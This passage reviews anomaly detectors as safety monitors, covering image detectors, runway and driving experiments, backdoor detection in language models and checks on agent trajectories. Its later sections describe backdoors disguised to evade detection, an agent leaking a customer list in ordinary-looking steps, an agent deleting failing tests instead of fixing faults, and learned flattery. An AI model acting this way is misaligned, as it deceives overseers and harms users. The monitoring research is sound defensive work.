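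*RODEO* (2025), whose method trains on artificial OOD examples, averaged an AUROC of 0.837 on clean images and 0.635 on attacked ones across several datasets. EXOE, a competing method without such protection, scored slightly higher on clean images (0.865) but dropped to 0.003 under attack. RODEO's advantage under attack is much larger than its disadvantage on clean images, but an AUROC of 0.635 still means that an attacked anomaly ranks below a normal image more than a third of the time.

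Other defences start from a pretrained network. *Killing it with Zero-Shot* (2025) takes features from a network already trained to resist adversarial examples and reports AUROCs up to 0.40 higher than earlier methods. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) protects a detector that needs only a few normal images of each product. Attacks lowered the detector's AUROC from above 0.75 to between 0.21 and 0.34. With the defence and four normal images, it scored 0.762 under attack on MVTec AD, but only 0.618 and 0.594 on two other product-image datasets. The defence lowered AUROC on clean images by at most 0.031, but it also lowered one measure of defect-localisation accuracy from 90.5% to 84.4%.

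ATD also relies on a robust pretrained network, and its generator produces features instead of images because features are easier to learn. These defences therefore lose one of the original advantages of GAN detectors, which is that they need only normal examples.

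## Can such a detector serve as a safety monitor for a deployed system?

A detector trained only on normal data can contribute to a safety monitor, but it is far from sufficient by itself. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks inputs, but a runtime monitor must decide on each input as it arrives, using a threshold its operators fixed in advance. It must also keep false alarms rare enough for people to tolerate, act before the protected system relies on the input, and trigger a response that leaves the system safe.

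Most encoder-based detectors need only milliseconds per input, so speed is rarely a problem. Deciding how the system should respond to an anomaly is harder. *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes* (Habib, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a design for self-driving cars called a *dependability cage*. One monitor checks whether the car's behaviour meets its safety requirements. A second, where an anomaly detector would fit, checks whether the current situation resembles those that engineers considered during development. If either monitor finds a problem, another component brings the car into a safe state, for example by reducing what the car does on its own, and the system records the data for the developers. Responding is easier for the vial inspection machine of Ferrari and colleagues, which can reject a suspicious strip, than for a car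 on a motorway, which can't simply stop.

### Setting the threshold before deployment

Normal inputs held back from training are enough to set the threshold, but a low false alarm rate requires many of them. For a rate of 0.1%, the threshold depends on only the single highest score if there are 1,000 held-back inputs, but on the top 100 scores if there are 100,000. The inputs also have to be varied. Successive frames of one video are nearly identical, so 100,000 frames from one afternoon's drive are much less informative than 100,000 varied inputs.

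GANomaly's published evaluation scales anomaly scores over the whole test set, which a live monitor can't do because most of its inputs have not arrived yet. Researchers also often use known anomalies to choose a threshold. The monitor's operators may not have any, and their results are then likely to be worse than the published ones.

### Most alarms are false when anomalies are rare

Suppose a monitor detects 90% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs. If it receives 1,000 anomalous inputs and 999,000 normal ones, it will raise 900 true alarms and 49,950 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be real.

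In general, if a share π of the inputs is anomalous, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Raising the detection rate would hardly help, because even if the monitor caught all 1,000 anomalies, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real at a detection rate of 90%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%.

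Whether this is tolerable depends on how much work each alarm creates. If a person spends one minute on each alarm, the monitor creates about 850 hours of work to find 900 anomalies. If an alarm only starts a second automatic check, 50,000 unnecessary checks per million inputs may be acceptable. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) suggests this arrangement for language models, with a monitor that needs little compute passing suspicious cases to one that needs more. If the second monitor confirmed 95% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, 855 real and about 500 false alarms would remain, so 63% would be real. This calculation assumes that the two monitors make different mistakes. If both raise false alarms on the same harmless inputs, the second check removes far fewer false alarms.

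### Unusual inputs are not the same as errors

An operator usually wants to know whether the protected system is about to make a mistake. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define a model's *scope* as the set of inputs on which it is correct. They argue that monitors should detect inputs outside this scope, whether or not those inputs resemble the training data.

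A detector of unfamiliar inputs can reject images that a classifier labels correctly and accept images that it mislabels. In one experiment, doubling the brightness of CIFAR-10 images reduced a classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every error it prevented. The classifier also mislabeled 6.3% of the unaltered images, and a monitor that looks only for unfamiliar inputs cannot be expected to catch those errors.

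Guérin and colleagues measured the effect by simulating a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every OOD input and accepts everything else. They tested two networks on each of 27 combinations of familiar and OOD images. The OOD images showed new classes, had an altered appearance or were adversarial examples. With new classes, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, and it missed more in the other tests. Every rejection of an image from a new class was justified, since a network can't correctly name a class it never learned. In the other tests, the detector also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

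These results probably overstate how useful OOD detection would be in practice, because OOD images made up a large part of each test. Suppose instead that 1% of a million inputs show new classes and that the network is wrong on 5% of the rest. A perfect OOD detector would catch 10,000 errors, about 17% of the total, and miss the other 49,500.

A monitor's performance on OOD inputs is also a poor guide to how well it detects the network's errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and found that they ranked differently on the two tasks. They also found that a monitor improves slightly if its normal data exclude training images that the network misclassifies. For a monitor that checks whether a network's features stay within the range seen in training, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in precision.

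The GAN detectors are poorly suited to predicting errors because they use no information from the model they protect. If two classifiers were trained on the same images, a GAN detector would flag the same inputs for both, even if one classifier made twice as many errors.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

In an experiment on synthetic images, Dario and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor together on a network that finds the runway during landing. The first monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the system's design range. The second compares four properties of the image, including brightness and saturation, with their usual ranges in the training images. The third checks whether values from the layer just before the network's output resemble those of correct detections.

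The test used 2,212 images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network made an error on 20.2% of them, under a strict standard for how closely its outline had to match the runway. The table gives each outcome as a percentage of all images:

| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Aircraft position | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
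| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Network's internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they also rejected 31.1% of all images even though the network had handled them correctly. Of the images that all three monitors accepted, 17.7% still contained an error, only slightly below the 20.2% without any monitor.

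The image-properties monitor, the only one of the three that tests for OOD inputs in the strict sense, caught hardly more errors than rejecting the same number of images at random would have. About 21% of the images it rejected contained an error, compared with 38% for the monitor that examines the network's internal values. This difference fits the argument that a monitor should use information from the protected model.

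The ranking reversed when the researchers damaged the images. With mild random noise, the image-properties monitor rejected almost every image, including all those on which the network failed, while the internal monitor caught only about an eighth of the errors. But the network was still correct on 68% of these noisy images, so most of the images that the image-properties monitor rejected were ones the network had classified correctly. With a medium level of frosted blur, the image-properties monitor caught less than a sixth of the errors.

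Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these still reject too many correct results to be used in safety-critical systems. Each time the monitor rejects an image during a landing, the pilot or another instrument has to supply the runway's position.

### When normal data change

A threshold that works on the first day may stop working as conditions change. Suppose the anomaly scores of normal inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, so that 5% of them exceed a threshold of 13.3. If a new camera or a change of season raises the mean to 12, the false alarm rate rises to 26%.

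The runway experiment suggests that a threshold can fail even without a gradual change. The paper gives the example of cutting off 1% of the training distribution. If the monitor did this at each end for each of its four properties, it would reject at most 8% of images like those used in training. In the experiment, it rejected 19% of the test images, which showed different runways and included some taken outside the intended flight conditions.

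One remedy, which Keenan and colleagues mention as an option, is to adjust the threshold continuously to recent scores. This keeps the number of alarms steady even when the share of anomalies changes. A threshold that always flags the highest 5% of recent scores will flag 5% of a day's inputs whether none or half of them are anomalous. A fault that develops slowly may never trigger an unusual number of alarms, because the threshold rises with the scores.

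Another approach is to keep the threshold fixed and monitor the alarm rate. Guérin and colleagues briefly suggest tracking the share of OOD inputs over time to detect a drop in performance. With a false alarm rate of 5%, 100 normal inputs should produce about five alarms. If the inputs are reasonably independent, twenty alarms would be strong evidence that something had changed, even if no single alarm meant much. The alarm rate doesn't show whether the change is harmful, so someone has to investigate, then either take the system out of service or retrain the detector on recent data, which may contain unnoticed anomalies.

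### GANomaly on driving scenes

Habib and colleagues tested whether GANomaly could recognise unfamiliar situations for the dependability cage. They first repeated the original experiment on handwritten digits and got similar results. They then used Berkeley DeepDrive, a collection of photographs taken from cars in cities, tunnels and residential areas, at different times of day and in different weather.

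Images with a rider, train, motorcycle or bicycle counted as anomalies, and all others counted as normal. The detector was trained on 6,239 normal images and tested on 902 normal and 957 anomalous ones. The researchers tried GANomaly's original score and a variant that uses the first encoder for both the image and its reconstruction. They used 98 anomalous test images to help choose the threshold, an advantage a real operator would not have.

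Neither score separated anomalous images from normal ones. One flagged 509 of the 957 anomalous images (53%), but also 49% of the normal ones. The other flagged only three anomalous images and 16 normal ones. It is unclear which score produced which result, because the paper's text and table are inconsistent.

The detector failed mainly because the network reproduced the unfamiliar objects. In one example, it reconstructed a motorcycle at the edge of the image as accurately as the rest of the scene. The anomalies were also small, so they had little influence on a latent vector that had to describe a whole street. Some labels were unhelpful too, such as "train" for an image in which no train is visible. Better labels would make the test fairer, but the network would still reproduce unfamiliar objects.

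The paper also reports an accuracy of 96.3%, which comes from scaling the normal and anomalous scores separately. Suppose the normal scores range from 2 to 10 and the anomalous ones from 2 to 4. A score of 3 then becomes 0.125 if the image is normal and 0.5 if it is anomalous. The paper's threshold of 0.47 classifies both images correctly, even though their original scores are identical. This scaling requires knowing beforehand whether each image is normal or anomalous, so it can't work in a car. Habib and colleagues conclude that GANomaly did not detect the unfamiliar scenes.

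This result comes from one dataset and one modified version of GANomaly, so other GAN detectors might do better. But a driving monitor would need to notice small, important differences like a bicycle on an otherwise ordinary street.

### Rejecting invalid test inputs

Generative models may be more useful before deployment, when nobody needs an immediate decision. Developers test networks by generating artificial inputs that expose errors. Some of these inputs are so distorted that the network's errors on them are poor evidence of how it performs in normal use. To filter out such inputs, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, used a variational autoencoder to estimate how probable each input is under the training data and rejected those below a threshold.

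They applied the detector to the output of three test generators for networks that recognise handwritten digits or house numbers. On average, it classified 42% of the generated inputs as invalid, and it rejected everything from one of the generators. Invalid inputs can make testing look more thorough than it is, because thoroughness is often measured by the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate. In one example, valid inputs activated 69% of the neurons, and adding invalid ones raised this to 81%.

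The researchers also built the autoencoder into one of the generators, so that the search favoured valid inputs. For the digit networks, this produced more than five times as many valid tests that caused errors. However, they used the same autoencoder to judge which tests were valid, so the comparison favours the generator that was optimised with it.

The researchers had no independent standard of validity, so they set the threshold for digits by using pictures of clothing as known invalid inputs. The autoencoder separated the two with few errors, but a distorted digit is much harder to judge than a shirt. Replacing the autoencoder with PixelCNN++, another generative model, changed the results considerably. PixelCNN++ rejected every input that one generator had produced for the digit networks, while the autoencoder had rejected fewer than half for three of the networks and almost none for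 the fourth.

Dola and colleagues also outline, but did not build, a "defensive" network for live use. A detector would check each input first, and the system would return an error message if the input was OOD. This network would face the same problems with thresholds and false alarms as any other monitor.

### Monitoring what happens inside a language model

For a language model, a monitor can examine the text, the model's internal activations or a record of its actions. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* uses information from inside the model to flag outputs that it produces for unusual reasons. For example, an image classifier might correctly label an image "aeroplane" because it has detected wings, or give the same label because someone has trained it to respond to a hidden checkerboard pattern. The second case deserves investigation.

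Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two language models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned a name from Alice's group and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned a name from Bob's group. The detectors learned from activations on easy questions with names from Alice's group. They then had to tell the two groups apart on harder questions with new names.

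The most familiar detector measured the Mahalanobis distance between a prompt's activations and those of the trusted examples. Its average AUROC was 0.816 for Mistral 7B and 0.741 for Llama 3.1 8B. For Mistral, the AUROC was 0.828 on questions where the correct method and the faulty rule gave the same answer, so the detector could separate the groups without a difference in answers.

The detectors' performance varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic, their average AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.97, depending on the operation and the model. On other tasks, the detectors performed close to chance on Llama. In some of these cases, Llama had never learned the faulty rule, so there was little to detect. But it had learned the rule for judging the sentiment of a text, and the average AUROC was still only 0.528. On one arithmetic task, the detectors separated the groups well even though Mistral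 had hardly learned to answer them differently. The detectors may have responded to the names instead of the faulty reasoning.

Combining detectors may not help much, because most activation-based detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks. The results of two of them had a correlation of 0.97. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works for all models and tasks, and that the method may be adequate only where failures are not very serious.

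Keenan and colleagues compare losses instead of activations. They make many copies of the model, each with small, controlled random changes to its weights. For each copy, they measure the loss on trusted examples and on the new input, using the original model's output as the correct answer. If the model processes two inputs with the same internal mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together across the copies. The score is the average correlation between the new input's losses and those of the trusted examples, and a low score signals an anomaly.

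Suppose three copies have losses of 1, 2 and 3 on a trusted example. A new input with losses of 2, 4 and 6 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted example, so it looks normal. An input with losses of 3, 1 and 3 has a correlation of 0, so it looks suspicious.

They tested this on models with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger activates. Here the triggered models replied with a hostile sentence. The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. The complex one was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. In the third case, the training also made triggered and normal activations look alike. The table gives AUROCs for Gemma 2 2B, with the fully trained version for the simple trigger:

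| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Variational autoencoder | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger | 0.943 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Complex trigger | 0.554 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

Of the methods compared, the variational autoencoder, which reconstructs activations, is the most similar to the GAN detectors, and it worked only on the simple trigger. The new method did far better, but the test may have been easy for it, because its score depends on the model's output and a hostile sentence in reply to an ordinary question is already conspicuous. A backdoor that caused a small error in a long answer would be a harder test. The method also takes more computation than a single pass through the model, and it requires examples where people trust both the model's internal reasoning and its answers.

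### Monitoring what agents do

Language models increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as search engines and databases. A monitor can compare an agent's sequence of steps with the sequences from successful runs.

Standard anomaly detectors do badly on a plan if they first average its steps, because one absurd step in ten has little effect on the average. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) tested three detectors on such averages, and the best, a variational autoencoder, reached an F1 score of 0.69. Advani's own detector reads the steps in order and tries to reconstruct them. It also learns to match each plan with its task, so it can flag a sensible plan that doesn't fit its task. Reconstruction alone gave an F1 of 0.75, matching alone 0.82, and the combination 0.92.

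The detector was trained on 5,752 good plans. For the main test, a language model inserted one to three wrong steps into other good plans. The detector caught 91% of the altered plans, and the published figures imply a false alarm rate of about 5%. At these rates, which are almost the same as in the example with one million inputs, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real if one plan in 1,000 were faulty. The detector also caught 86% and 92% of the failures in two outside collections, but these contained no good plans, so false alarms could not be measured. Advani chose the threshold using artificial anomalies. Performance fell on plans with more than ten steps.

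*Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) looks for failures that produce no clear error message, such as an agent choosing the wrong tool or repeating itself. The data are recorded runs of two multi-agent systems, one for stock market questions and one for research and writing. Sixteen features describe each run, including the number of steps, the tools used and the time taken. SVDD, a one-class method that draws a boundary around normal runs, classified 96% of the stock market runs and 90% of the research runs correctly. XGBoost, which also learns from labelled failures, reached 98% and 95%.

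Accuracy overstates how well the detectors work here because more than 60% of the runs were failures. For the research system, SVDD caught 84 of 86 failures, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 12 of the 49 normal runs, a false alarm rate of 24%. The researchers also made the task easier by counting a run as a failure if it used the same agent or tool twice, which a detector given the number of steps can easily pick up.

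Two other studies show different uses of such records. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) learns how a language model's internal representations change from step to step in successful runs, then looks for the steps in a failed run that depart from this pattern. The method explains a failure after someone has noticed it. *TrajAD* (2026) uses supervised learning, so it needs labelled examples of errors.

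Johnston and colleagues, Keenan and colleagues, Advani, and Pathak and colleagues tested detectors on language models or agents. Their detectors use distances, ordinary autoencoders, one-class boundaries or correlations, and none trains an encoder against a discriminator. A likely reason is that a language model already provides rich internal features, so there is less need to learn new ones with a GAN.

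### Harm that looks ordinary

An anomaly detector flags rare behaviour, but harmful behaviour may not be rare in any feature the detector measures. Suppose an office agent opens a customer list, compresses it and emails it. Employees request each of these steps every day, often in that order. If the agent sends the list to a thief, only the address differs. A detector that counts steps and measures their duration can't detect that difference. One that also checks addresses might, but people write to new addresses all the time, so most of its alarms would be false.

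In Pathak and colleagues' stock market test, SVDD missed 16 of the 438 failures, including all 13 that XGBoost missed. In these runs, the agents typically took a short but wrong path without repeating themselves or causing an error, and the features stayed within their normal range. XGBoost missed its 13 even though it had been trained on labelled examples of other failures.

Behaviour that is common in the training data is even harder to detect, because the detector learns it as normal. Suppose a programming agent sometimes deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault, and the developers record these runs as successes. A detector trained on those records will probably not flag the next deletion. It might instead flag a run where the agent spends an unusually long time fixing the fault properly.

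Checking the training data may not remove such behaviour. Johnston and colleagues give the example of flattery, which language models can learn because it influences the people who rate their answers, even if those people don't realise it. The same people might then approve flattering answers as trusted examples for the detector.
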